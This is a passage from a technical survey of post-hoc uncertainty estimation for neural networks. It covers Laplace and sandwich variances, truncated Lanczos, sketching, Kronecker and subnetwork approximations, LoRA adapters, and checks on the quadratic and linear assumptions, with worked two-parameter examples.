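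In the sine-curve experiment, detection improved even when some estimated eigenvectors were far from the true ones. Madras and colleagues suggest that the errors mostly fell outside the flat directions, because that small network has few of them. This explanation doesn't apply to a network with 1.37 million parameters and m = 3,000, where 99.8% of the directions are flat.

### What truncation removes

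Any method that keeps only the top eigenvectors needs a rule for handling the rest. The right rule depends on how much weight the variance formula gives to low-curvature directions.

| Formula | Weight of a direction with curvature h | Weight when h is far below λ |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, damped | 1/(h + λ) | About 1/λ, the maximum |
| Sandwich with equal noise, damped | h/(h + λ)² | About h/λ², close to 0 |
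| Local ensemble | 0 if steep, 1 if flat | 1 |

Dropping the small eigenvalues from an inverse removes its largest terms. In the two-parameter example without damping, keeping only the steep direction reduces the variance at (1, 1) from 12.625 to 0.125. The remedy is to treat every discarded direction as perfectly flat and give it the weight 1/λ. This doesn't require the discarded eigenvectors, because the squared components of g over all directions add up to ‖g‖²:

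variance ≈ σ² [ Σ_{j≤k} (vⱼᵀg)²/(hⱼ + λ) + (‖g‖² − Σ_{j≤k} (vⱼᵀg)²)/λ ].

Sharma and colleagues point out that this always overestimates the damped variance, and they consider overestimating the safer error. The size of the error depends on λ. In the example, with one eigenvector kept and λ = 1, the formula gives 0.60 at (1, 1), where the exact value is 0.58. With λ = 0.01 it gives 50.1 instead of 10.1, because the curvature of 0.04 in the discarded direction is then larger than λ. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* similarly reports an approximation error close to zero when the smallest eigenvalue, including the weight penalty, is near the penalty rate.

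The sandwich weight is largest at h = λ, where it equals 1/(4λ). A truncated sandwich should therefore keep the eigenvectors down to curvatures well below λ and drop the rest. Giving the dropped directions a weight of 1/λ would add prior variance that the formula doesn't contain. The sandwich also needs a second decomposition, since its middle matrix has its own eigenvectors.

Local ensembles have no truncation error, because their score needs only the steep eigenvectors. Errors come only from inaccurate eigenvectors and the choice of m.

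### Measuring the discarded variance

A truncated Lanczos run also gives an approximate inverse, QT⁻¹Qᵀ, where the columns of Q are the vectors qₖ. This approximation assigns zero variance to directions orthogonal to every qₖ. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) estimates the missing variance and adds it back.

The two-parameter example shows why this is harder than it seems. After one step from q₁ = (1, 1)/√2, the truncated inverse gives a predictive variance of 0.495 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, −1). The correct value at both inputs is 12.625. Adding the unexplored direction q₂ with its own curvature of 2.02 gives only 0.495 at (1, −1). A step along q₂ on its own is expensive, but combining it with a step along q₁ can keep the parameters on the flat axis. If q₁ can adjust, the effective curvature along q₂ is

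2.02 − 1.98²/2.02 = 0.079,

and this gives the correct variance of 12.625. The explored direction also needs a correction, for the same reason.

In general, the explored and unexplored directions interact only through the last recorded length, βₘ. Fifen and colleagues keep this interaction exactly. They give all the remaining unexplored directions the same variance, the average of their true variances. To estimate that average, they draw random vectors, remove the explored components, and start a short Lanczos run from each one, removing the explored components again at every step. For N runs of l steps, this takes N × l additional matrix-vector products. The bias of the estimate shrinks exponentially with l, and its sampling variance shrinks as 1/N.

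The method was tested on an image classifier with 11,878 parameters, small enough to compute the exact Laplace approximation. The likelihood and calibration of the corrected version matched those of the exact one within the standard errors. The method was also applied to a network with about 673,000 parameters to show that it scales.

Using one average for all the remaining directions is exact only if their curvatures are equal. The bound on the error grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature among them, and damping limits this ratio. An unfamiliar input may have most of its gradient along the flattest directions, and its estimated variance would then still be too low. The method also stores every Lanczos vector, so it doesn't reduce the memory problem.

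### Sketching

Sketching multiplies large vectors or matrices by a random matrix to compress them while approximately preserving lengths and angles. It can be used here in two ways, which offer different savings.

Sharma and colleagues save time by computing the top k eigenvectors from a compressed copy of the Fisher matrix. They build the copy in one pass through the training data, with one backward pass per network output for each example. Lanczos needs a new matrix-vector product for every eigenvector, and each exact product takes another pass through the data. However, the compressed copy should have at least 6k + 4 columns of length p, the number of parameters. For 3,000 eigenvectors and 10 million parameters, it takes up about 720 GB during the pass, six times the size of the final result. On rotated digits, detection improved with k, but with diminishing returns.

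Miani and colleagues use sketching to save memory. They run the version of Lanczos that keeps only three vectors at a time, compress each new vector from length p to length s, and discard the original. At the end they make the compressed vectors perpendicular to one another, which removes the duplicates. They prove that doing this after compression gives nearly the same result as doing it before. For each test input, the method compresses the gradient in the same way and subtracts its components along the compressed vectors. With s = 100,000, the 3,000 vectors for the 10-million-parameter network take about 1.2 GB instead of 120 GB.

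For a network with one output, the error is roughly √(k/s) times ‖g‖², the full squared length of the gradient, ignoring constants and logarithms. In this case √(k/s) is about 0.17. For a familiar input, the score is a small difference between two large numbers, so an error of that size could hide it completely.

In tests of the sketched score, every method could use only as much memory as three vectors of length p. This limit favors the sketch, because ordinary methods can then store only about three eigenvectors. On a network with 4 million parameters trained on celebrity faces, the sketched score detected images of food with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for ordinary local ensembles. The largest network was an image classifier with 200 million parameters, trained on ImageNet with eight classes held out. The sketched score's AUROC for detecting these classes ranged from 0.37 to 0.83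 and was higher than that of ordinary local ensembles for seven of them. On the smallest network, with 15,000 parameters, the sketched score's AUROC was only 0.26 for distinguishing images of clothing from the digits it was trained on, while a diagonal Laplace approximation reached 0.94.

Computation also grows with the number of outputs, since each output has its own gradient. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the score needs 1,000 backward passes per image. The method of Sharma and colleagues has to hold all these gradients in memory at once. Miani and colleagues could not run it on the largest network because the gradients would take 800 GB.

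### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored matrices

The simplest approximation to the curvature matrix keeps only its diagonal, so the variance is σ² Σᵢ gᵢ²/(Dᵢ + λ), where Dᵢ is the curvature for parameter i alone. This requires one pass over the data and storage for p numbers, but ignores all correlations between parameters.

The diagonal approximation can be seriously wrong when two features usually change together. The matrix T from the Lanczos example, with 2.02 on the diagonal and 1.98 elsewhere, is the Hessian of a model with two such features. Its diagonal entries are equal, so with σ² = 0.5 the diagonal formula gives every gradient of length 1 a variance of about 0.25. The true variance is 0.125 if the gradient points along (1, 1) and 12.5 if it points along (1, −1), so the approximation overestimates the first by a factor of about 2 and underestimates the second by a factor of about 50.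 Even so, the diagonal was good enough to rank the weather forecasts of Schmitt and colleagues.

Kronecker factorization keeps correlations between weights within each layer. For one training example, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product baᵀ, where a is the layer's input and b is the gradient with respect to its output. The entries of the layer's curvature block are therefore averages of products aᵢaⱼbₖbₗ. The factorization replaces each average with the product of two averages, one of aᵢaⱼ and one of bₖbₗ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace a block with 10¹² entries. The inverse of the approximate block is the Kronecker product of the two matrices' inverses.

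This approximation loses the correlations between layers and any connection between a and b, for example if the inputs that activate a layer most strongly also produce the largest errors. EKFAC (George et al., 2018) partly corrects for the missing connection between a and b. It keeps the eigenvectors of the two small matrices but replaces the eigenvalues with the average squared gradient along each combined direction. This makes the curvature along these directions correct, though they may still not be the true eigenvectors.

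Nodet and George use this refinement for both their estimators. HeC3 uses it twice, once for the Gauss-Newton matrix and once for the middle matrix of its formula. They can store both matrices and reuse them for every prediction. They applied the estimators to networks as large as BERT, a language model they used to classify film reviews.

### Subnetworks and the last layer

A subnetwork method treats only a chosen set of parameters as uncertain and fixes the others at their trained values. It keeps all correlations between parameters in the set. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (Raha, Khare and Patra, 2026) proves that any such method underestimates the average variance of the full Laplace approximation, and that adding parameters to the set never widens the gap.

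Using only a subnetwork cannot increase the estimated variance at any input. The full variance factor gᵀA⁻¹g is the maximum over all directions v of (gᵀv)²/(vᵀAv), the squared change in the prediction divided by the curvature. A subnetwork restricts v to some of the parameters, and a maximum over fewer directions cannot be larger. The same argument applies to the truncated Lanczos inverse, which restricts v to the explored directions, but not to the diagonal and Kronecker approximations, which change A itself.

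The choice of parameters matters a lot. An earlier rule picks those with the smallest diagonal Hessian entries, which are the most uncertain if correlations don't matter. Raha and colleagues instead pick those with the largest average squared prediction gradient over a reference dataset, because these affect the predictions most. A second version starts with twice as many candidates as needed and picks from them one at a time, taking correlations into account.

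If the reference data are the training data, the new rule picks the parameters with the highest Gauss-Newton curvature, which is the opposite of the earlier rule. In the two-parameter example, it keeps θ₁ and gives a variance of 0.125 at (1, 1), where the full value is 12.625. The earlier rule keeps θ₂ and gives 12.5 there, but 0 at (1, 0). The new rule makes sense for inputs like those in the training data, which are the inputs that the theory of Raha and colleagues averages over. However, it may discard the parameters that matter for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

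The simplest subnetwork is the last layer. The last-layer approximation treats the rest of the network as a fixed function that turns an input into d features, and applies the Laplace formula to the linear model on top. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set the width of prediction intervals, and gives training examples with noisier outcomes less weight in the curvature. The approximation needs no backward pass at test time, and the prediction is exactly linear in the uncertain weights. But it ignores uncertainty about the features, so the estimated variance stays low if the network maps an unfamiliar input to features typical of the training data.

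Results differ on how much the estimate loses when it uses only the last layers. Nodet and George ranked CIFAR-10 test images by estimated variance and measured how well the ranking identified the network's mistakes. For a convolutional network, Ho reached an AUROC of 0.85 with all layers and 0.67 with the last layer alone, while HeC3 fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. For a vision transformer, Ho fell from 0.75 to 0.68 and HeC3 from 0.75 to 0.71. Sharma and colleagues found that restricting their method to the last few layers often improved the detection of unfamiliar images. They kept at least two layers, and for the larger models the memory saved let them use more eigenvectors. They suspect that early layers compute generic features that are little help in recognizing unfamiliar images.

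The table compares the resources needed for a single output. The storage figures are based on 10 million parameters, k = 3,000 directions or subnetwork parameters, a compressed length of s = 100,000 and d = 1,000 last-layer features.

| Approximation | Work once | Storage | Work per test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanczos | k Hessian-vector products | 120 GB | Gradient, then kp multiplications |
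| One-pass sketch | One pass over the data | 120 GB (720 GB during the pass) | Gradient, then kp multiplications |
| Sketched Lanczos | k matrix-vector products | 1.2 GB | Gradient, compression, then ks multiplications |
| Diagonal | One pass | 40 MB | Gradient, then p multiplications |
| Kronecker with corrected eigenvalues | Two passes and two eigendecompositions per layer | About 120 MB | Gradient, then two matrix products per layer |
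| Subnetwork | One pass to choose, one to build, and a k × k inversion | 36 MB | Gradient, then k² multiplications |
| Last layer | One pass without gradients and a d × d inversion | 4 MB | d² multiplications |

### Language models

For language models, most work applies the Laplace approximation to adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing each large weight matrix and training a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices of rank r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

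According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply uncertainty quantification to these adapters. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, fine-tunes the adapter as usual and then places a Gaussian distribution around the resulting weights. Even for the adapter alone, the exact curvature matrix is too large to compute. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the method replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, then approximates the full Fisher matrix with a separate Kronecker factorization for each linear layer.

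The Kronecker factors are still large. In the example above, one factor for each thin matrix has 4,096² entries, as many as the frozen matrix. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only the leading directions of the factors. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that storage then grows only in proportion to the size of the adapter. The covariance is (F + λI)⁻¹, where F is the approximate Fisher matrix, so the dropped directions get the full prior variance 1/λ.

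At test time, the method uses the linearized Laplace approximation to get a Gaussian over the logits, samples from it and averages the resulting probabilities. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) includes this procedure in a benchmark of models that process both images and text. The procedure requires backpropagation through the model for each test input, which *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* describes as a limitation where computing resources are scarce.

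*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reduces the problem further by treating only an r × r matrix between the two thin matrices as uncertain. A diagonal covariance then requires r² numbers per layer, or 64 for r = 8. A Kronecker version requires on the order of r⁴, or about 4,000, but keeps the correlations within each layer. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* instead applies the Fisher and Kronecker approximations to a trained language model without adapters.

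Another way to reduce computation is to drop the curvature. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier give every parameter the same variance and no correlations, so the estimate varies only with the length of the gradient. This requires no training data, but the estimate no longer reflects which parameter directions the data determine. Adapter methods need only the fine-tuning data, so their variance includes the uncertainty those examples leave about the adapter but not the uncertainty from pretraining.

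Adapters with a distribution over their weights have been used with much larger models than the 200-million-parameter classifier of Miani and colleagues. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports results for language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and up to 30 billion for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. But its method learns the distribution during fine-tuning, so it is not post-hoc and does not use the curvature of a finished model. The method improved calibration most when the test data differed from the training data, and the paper found that post-hoc methods remained effective when the difference was small.

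## The assumptions behind the estimate and what happens when they fail

The variance formulas assume that training has reached a minimum, the loss is quadratic around it, the predictions are linear in the parameters, and the curvature measures how tightly the data constrain each parameter. Real networks violate all four assumptions to some degree, so the estimate can be wrong even with an exact Hessian. Some violations distort the variance far more than others.

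### Training that stops short of a minimum

The quadratic approximation to the loss has no slope term because the slope is zero at a minimum. If training stopped elsewhere, a leftover gradient b remains:

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + bᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ.

The Laplace approximation and the sandwich formula both assume that the loss gradients sum to zero at the trained weights. If they sum to a nonzero vector b, the minimum of the quadratic approximation to the loss is at δ = −H⁻¹b from the trained weights, so the Laplace approximation centers its Gaussian in the wrong place. The sandwich formula then overstates the variance of the bootstrap draws by (gᵀH⁻¹b)²/n.

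Where the curvature is low, the gradient can be tiny even when the parameters are still far from the minimum. Suppose the two-parameter model starts at θ₂ = 1 and stops after 100 steps at θ₂ = 0.37. The remaining gradient is only 0.015, but dividing it by the curvature of 0.04 gives 0.37, the full distance left to the minimum. A better check than the gradient's size is to compare the shift in the prediction, gᵀH⁻¹b, with the predictive standard deviation. At the input (1, 1), the shift is 0.37 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so centering the estimate away from the minimum has little effect there.

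Early stopping has a larger effect on the variance itself. After 100 steps, θ₂ equals 0.37 times its starting value plus 0.63 times the value that fits the data best. New labels for the same inputs change only the second part, so they give θ₂ a variance of 0.63² × 12.5, or about 5. The undamped formula gives 12.5, which is too high because the formula assumes that the data have had their full effect. A damping of 0.023 would also scale the effect of the data on θ₂ by 0.63.

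At a saddle point, the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, so its plain inverse can't be used, and the usual remedy is to replace it with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains what influence functions compute in that case. It constructs a modified training problem that the trained network already solves exactly, even if the network never reached a minimum of the original loss. The modified problem penalizes any change in the parameters or in the predictions on the training data. For squared error, the penalty on predictions amounts to replacing each label with the network's own prediction. The influence function approximates how the solution to this modified problem changes when one example is given less weight. It leaves out the improvement that would come from training for longer, which a real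 retraining run includes.

To test this, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples, chosen at random, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes after three kinds of training. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the results of training on the modified problem, 0.22 with further training from the trained weights, and −0.55 with retraining from the original starting point. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09, in the same order. Twenty deletions are too few to estimate the low correlations precisely, but they are clearly lower than those for the modified problem. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adds that the modified problem is well defined even if the network has more parameters than the data can determine.

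### A derivation without convexity

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) explains the low correlations differently. Training is random, so each dataset produces a distribution of networks, and deleting one example shifts this distribution only slightly. Comparing single runs therefore mostly measures noise. The goal should be to predict the shift in the distribution.

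They derive influence functions from the training process and not from the minimum. Let r be the change in the parameters per unit change in the weight of example k. Differentiating each step of gradient descent with step size η gives, for full batches,

r ← (I − ηH) r + η∇ℓₖ,

where H and ∇ℓₖ belong to the current parameters. If both stay roughly constant, r approaches H⁻¹∇ℓₖ, which is the influence function up to its sign. In the two-parameter model, the component along θ₂ covers 63% of the way in 100 steps and 99% in 500, so this recursion also reproduces the effect of early stopping.

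The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps on a loss that need not be convex. If a run converges to a local minimum, r converges to the influence function plus a component along the exactly flat directions. If it converges to a saddle point, r diverges. The theorem also requires that the loss gradient of example k has no component along the exactly flat directions, that gradient descent near the minimum converges fast enough, and that every nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian stays above some positive bound. The last condition is probably the hardest for real networks to meet, because their Hessians have many eigenvalues that are tiny but not zero.

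In a regression on concrete strength, the correlation between the influence functions and the recursion rose to about 90% late in training. The missing flat component hardly mattered, because the prediction gradients had almost no component in the flat directions. This result is less reassuring for unfamiliar inputs, whose gradients can have large components in those directions.

The theorem justifies using influence functions to simulate resampling around each trained network, but it does not establish how far apart networks from different runs are. The distribution can also change in ways that an average does not reflect. In a one-dimensional regression by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one example shifted the mean prediction modestly but sharply increased the spread.

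All these methods also assume that changing one example leaves the rest of the dataset fixed. Rege (2026) notes in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that this assumption fails in reinforcement learning, for example, where changing one example alters the model and therefore the data it collects later.

### Choosing λ away from a minimum

If the trained weights do not minimize the penalized loss, the estimate suffers most when the damping is chosen using the model evidence, because that method assumes they do. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) show in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that ignoring this mismatch can make the error bars wider than the overall spread of the outcomes.

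Their remedy keeps the prediction gradients of the trained network but finds new weights for the linearized model. The linearized model's penalized loss is convex, so it has a well-defined minimum. The method alternates between minimizing this loss and choosing λ from the evidence at the new weights. The mean prediction still comes from the original network, so only the error bars change.

For a ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average test loss from 0.57 to 0.19, with one λ for the whole network. Using a simplified form of the linear model reduced it further, to 0.11. Longer training was not a substitute, because in tests on smaller networks the error bars from the two ways of choosing λ moved further apart as training continued.

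### How far the loss stays quadratic

The Laplace approximation requires the loss to be quadratic over the full width of its Gaussian, and the simulated bootstrap and local ensembles require it to be quadratic as far as they move the parameters. The Hessian does not measure how far the quadratic region extends.

In the product network θ₁θ₂x from the section on inverse curvature, a direction that is flat at the solution becomes steep farther away. Moving a distance s from the solution (1, 1) along the flat direction (1, −1)/√2 raises the loss ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)² to s⁴/8, which is about 0.00001 at s = 0.1, 0.125 at s = 1 and 10 at s = 3. The curvature along this line is 1.5s², so it is 1.5 at s = 1, compared with 2 along the steepest direction at the solution.

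In classifiers, the region where the quadratic approximation holds can be extremely small. The loss on a confidently classified example is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. If the margin falls at rate a along some direction, a step of length s multiplies the loss by e^(as). The quadratic approximation to this factor is 1 + as + ½(as)². It is accurate when the product as is well below 1, but at as = 5 it gives 18.5, while the true factor is about 148.

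Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, observed this shape in six small models, including transformers trained on modular arithmetic and image classifiers. The loss is quadratic in a narrow region they call the core, then rises much faster in what they call the wall. In one transformer, the margins averaged 17, but the rates at which they changed had a standard deviation of about 230,000. By their analysis, the core's width is on the order of 1/230,000, comparable to the size of a single optimizer update. A Gaussian many updates wide would extend far beyond such a core.

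They looked only along the optimizer's update direction, just before the loss spiked. These are unfavorable cases, so the results show that the quadratic region can be tiny but not that it usually is. When the loss rises faster than its quadratic approximation, the Gaussian is too wide and the estimated variance is too high. Tang and colleagues found that the rise slows again further out. If the loss grows more slowly than the quadratic over the relevant range, the estimated variance is too low.

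### How far the prediction stays linear

The formula gᵀΣg requires predictions to be linear in the parameters. The simulated bootstrap doesn't need this at the final stage, because it runs the full network at each set of changed parameters. But running the network at random Gaussian draws of the parameters brings back the poor fit that linearization avoids.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, explain this poor fit geometrically. Parameters that give the same training predictions lie on curved surfaces, and the flat directions are only tangent to them. In the product network, a long straight step along the tangent leaves the hyperbola θ₁θ₂ = 1 and changes the predictions. The linearized network's predictions stay the same because linearization replaces the curve with its tangent. Roy and colleagues improved the fit by replacing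 the single Gaussian step with many short random ones, recomputing the flat directions each time. They also found that sampling did less harm when they added training data, which leaves fewer flat directions.

Very wide networks are nearly linear in their parameters. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of W units,

f(x) = (1/√W) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼx),

where φ is the activation function. Each derivative with respect to a hidden weight is of order 1/√W, and the squares of W such terms add up to a number of order 1. The second derivatives with respect to the hidden weights form a diagonal matrix with entries of order 1/√W. The gradient therefore stays the same size as the layer widens, while its rate of change shrinks toward zero.

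Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, turn this into a theorem about training. They compare a network with its linear expansion around the random starting parameters θ₀, and train both from θ₀ on the same data. For a large enough width, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the two outputs differ by at most

C (log W)ᶜ / √W

at every input in a bounded region and at every moment of training. The constants C and c do not depend on W. Apart from the logarithm, a hundredfold increase in width cuts the bound by a factor of ten.

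Cross-entropy needs an extra condition. If each label gives probability 1 to one class, the loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so the parameters move without limit and the linear expansion fails. Adding a penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the parameters toward their starting values θ₀, prevents this. Ordinary weight decay does not replace this penalty, because it pulls the parameters toward zero. The other way to prevent the failure is to give every class a positive target probability, as label smoothing does.

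The researchers tested the conditions on a four-layer network that separated odd from even MNIST digits. They tracked the squared length of the prediction gradient at three inputs, which stays constant during training if the network is linear. With ordinary labels and no penalty, it diverged. With label smoothing, it converged to a value clearly different from its initial one. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it barely changed, even in fairly narrow networks.

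The theorem is only a limited guarantee for post-hoc methods. It gives no value for C, so it cannot be used to certify a particular network. It also covers only parameters within a fixed distance of θ₀. The squared length of a draw with equal variance in all flat directions grows with the number of parameters, so draws for a large network can fall outside that distance.

Even when the linearity assumption holds exactly, the Laplace variance can differ from the variance across random starts. Plenk and colleagues approximate the variance across starts and show that, under a simplifying assumption about the starting outputs, the Laplace variance is never lower. For example, with squared error, β = 0.01 and a single training example whose prediction has variance 1 before training, the Laplace variance at that example is 0.0099 and the variance across starts is 0.0001. At an input whose gradient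 is perpendicular to that of the training example, both variances remain at their initial value.

Narrower networks have no comparable guarantee. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error for a deleted example shrank as they widened a small network, but rose sharply as they deleted more examples. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so accuracy for single deletions doesn't carry over to it. The linearization can either underestimate or overestimate how much a prediction changes.

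### Confident classifiers look unconstrained

For a classifier, the Gauss-Newton matrix depends on both the network's confidence and the prediction gradients. With two classes, each training example contributes p(1 − p)g(xₙ)g(xₙ)ᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of its correct class. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of a star classifier in which stars near the decision boundary contribute most of the curvature.

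As training continues, p approaches 1 and the curvature approaches zero. Tang and colleagues prove that the whole Hessian goes to zero if p approaches 1 for every training example and the derivatives of the logits stay bounded. An example at p = 0.9999 contributes about 2,500 times less curvature than one at p = 0.5. The formula then treats the parameters as almost unconstrained, even though the data have not changed.

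The inverse curvature and the sandwich react in opposite ways. The table shows this for the simplest case, a single parameter that is the logit of one training example, with a damping of 0.01.

| p | Curvature p(1 − p) | Laplace variance of the logit | Sandwich variance of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 99 | 0.0001 |

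As a classifier becomes confident, the loss curvature shrinks and the Laplace variance rises toward the prior variance, 1/λ. The sandwich variance instead falls toward zero, because its middle factor, the squared loss gradient (1 − p)², shrinks faster than the curvature. The two formulas agree for an uncertain classifier but can differ by a factor of a million for a confident one. For local ensembles, almost every direction then looks flat, so a fixed flatness threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

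The large Laplace variance is partly justified. The example fits about equally well with a logit of 5 or 50, so the data do not bound the logit from above. They do bound it from below, but the quadratic approximation does not capture this. At p = 0.99 the logit is 4.6, and without damping its standard deviation is 10. About a third of the Gaussian therefore lies below zero, where the network would misclassify the example. Under the quadratic approximation, the loss rises by only 0.10 as the logit falls to zero, but the actual rise is 0.68.

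The Laplace approximation tends to make confident classifiers underconfident. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) reports this underconfidence in one case even as the weight penalty approaches zero, and describes temperature scaling as the more reliable way to control calibration.

A simple check is to compare the average of 1 − p on the training data with the error rate on held-out data. If the first is 0.1% and the second is 5%, the network's overconfidence may have reduced the curvature by a factor of up to about 50.

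### The same function with different weights

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged. In the network w₁ReLU(w₂x) of Roy and colleagues, the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) define the same function. But with one training example at x = 1 and squared error, the largest curvature of the loss is 2 for the first pair and 100 for the second.

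Replacing θ₂ with 100φ in the two-parameter model makes the prediction θ₁x₁ + 100φx₂. The model can still represent exactly the same functions, but its Hessian changes from diag(4, 0.04) to diag(4, 400).

| Estimate | Variance or score at (1, 0) | Same, rescaled | At (1, 1) | Same, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, no damping | 0.125 | 0.125 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Laplace, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 12.6 |
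| Local ensemble, m = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without damping, the larger gradient and the larger curvature cancel. Damping prevents this because it adds the same λ to the curvature of every parameter, regardless of scale. Local ensembles depend on the scale even more, since rescaling makes θ₁ the flat direction. The input (1, 0) then goes from having no uncertainty to having the same uncertainty as (1, 1).

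Many modern networks have normalization layers, which divide activations by their standard deviation. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by any positive constant k therefore doesn't change the network's output. Antorán and colleagues point out that the penalized loss then has no minimum, because shrinking k always reduces the penalty. The value of k at the end of training depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and it affects the error bars when all the weights share a single λ.

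The dependence on k provably disappears if each normalized group of weights has its own λ, chosen from the evidence of the linearized model. In experiments, using separate values of λ helped an image-reconstruction network a lot and classifiers with normalization layers a little, but it made the results worse for a small ResNet without such layers.

### Checks on one trained network

Two of these assumptions are easy to test directly, without any retraining:

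1. Draw several parameter changes δ from the covariance Σ that the method uses.
2. Compute the training loss at θ* + tδ and θ* − tδ for a few values of t, such as ¼, ½ and 1.
3. Run the network at the same parameters on familiar and unfamiliar test inputs, and compare each change in the prediction with the linear value tg(x)ᵀδ.

If the loss is quadratic, the average rise in loss at +tδ and −tδ is ½t²δᵀHδ, so doubling t quadruples it. Over many draws of δ at t = 1, the rise should average ½ tr(HΣ), which is 0.5 for the undamped two-parameter model. Half the difference between the losses at +tδ and −tδ estimates tbᵀδ, the change in loss caused by the leftover slope.

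| Result | Likely cause | Error in the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rise grows faster than t² | The loss turns steep | Too high |
| Rise grows more slowly than t² | The loss levels off | Too low |
| Actual prediction changes are smaller than linear ones | The network saturates | Too high |
| Actual prediction changes are larger than linear ones | The gradient grows along δ | Too low |
| Losses at the two signs differ a lot | Leftover gradient or a one-sided loss | Wrong center |

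In the product network, a step of 1 along the flat direction raises the loss by 0.125 and a step of ½ raises it by 0.0078. The ratio is 16, whereas a quadratic loss would give 4. The network also fails the prediction check, because the linear formula predicts no change in the output when the output does change.

When the loss test fails, the variance from the linearized Laplace approximation may still rank the inputs well, because the method never runs the network at the changed parameters. But it is then the variance of a linear model, and many of the parameter settings it is computed over would not fit the training data in the real network.

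The remaining check is to repeat the estimate with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller, and again after rescaling a few layers without changing the function the network computes. If this changes the ranking of test inputs by estimated variance, the ranking depends on arbitrary choices of scale as well as on the data.

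## What retrained networks show that one solution cannot

The checks in the previous section all concern one trained network. Retraining with a new seed or dataset would give a different network, and the curvature at one solution reveals some of these differences much better than others.

### Seed variance and resampling variance

A prediction f depends on the dataset D and on the seed. The law of total variance splits the variance of f into two parts:

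Var(f) = E_D[Var_seed(f | D)] + Var_D(E_seed[f | D]).

Seed variance is the variance across seeds for one dataset, averaged over datasets. Resampling variance is the variance across datasets after averaging over seeds. Suppose two networks trained on one dataset predict 1 and 3, and two networks trained on another predict 2 and 4. The variance within each pair is 1 and the variance of the pair averages, 2 and 3, is 0.25, which add up to the total variance of 1.25.

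A deep ensemble measures only the seed variance, and *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) points out that adding members does not change that. With a quadratic loss, we can work out exactly which part of the variance each curvature method estimates.

### Random starts on a quadratic loss

Let δ₀ be the difference between the random starting parameters and the minimum θ*. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, this difference shrinks at the rate Hδ. After time t it is

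δ(t) = e^(−Ht) δ₀.

The matrix e^(−Ht) has the same eigenvectors as H, and it multiplies the component along an eigenvector of curvature h by e^(−ht). If every starting parameter has variance s², independently of the others, the predictive variance across seeds is

seed variance at x = s² gᵀe^(−2Ht)g = s² Σⱼ (vⱼᵀg)² e^(−2hⱼt).

In the two-parameter example, let s² be 1 and t be 25, which corresponds to the 100 steps of size 0.25 in the first section. The weight e^(−2ht) is then practically zero for θ₁, whose curvature is 4, and e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 for θ₂, whose curvature is 0.04. The seed variance is therefore practically zero at the input (1, 0) and about 0.135 at (1, 1).

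Resampling variance follows from the early-stopping calculation in the previous section, where the final parameters combined the starting value, with weight e^(−ht), and the best fit to the data, with weight 1 − e^(−ht). If the inputs stay fixed and the labels get new noise of variance σ², the best fit has variance σ²/h, so

resampling variance at x = σ² Σⱼ (vⱼᵀg)² (1 − e^(−hⱼt))² / hⱼ.

The table gives both variances at (1, 1), with σ² = 0.5 as before.

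| Training time t | Seed variance | Resampling variance | Inverse curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 12.6 |
| 25 | 0.135 | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| 250 | about 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

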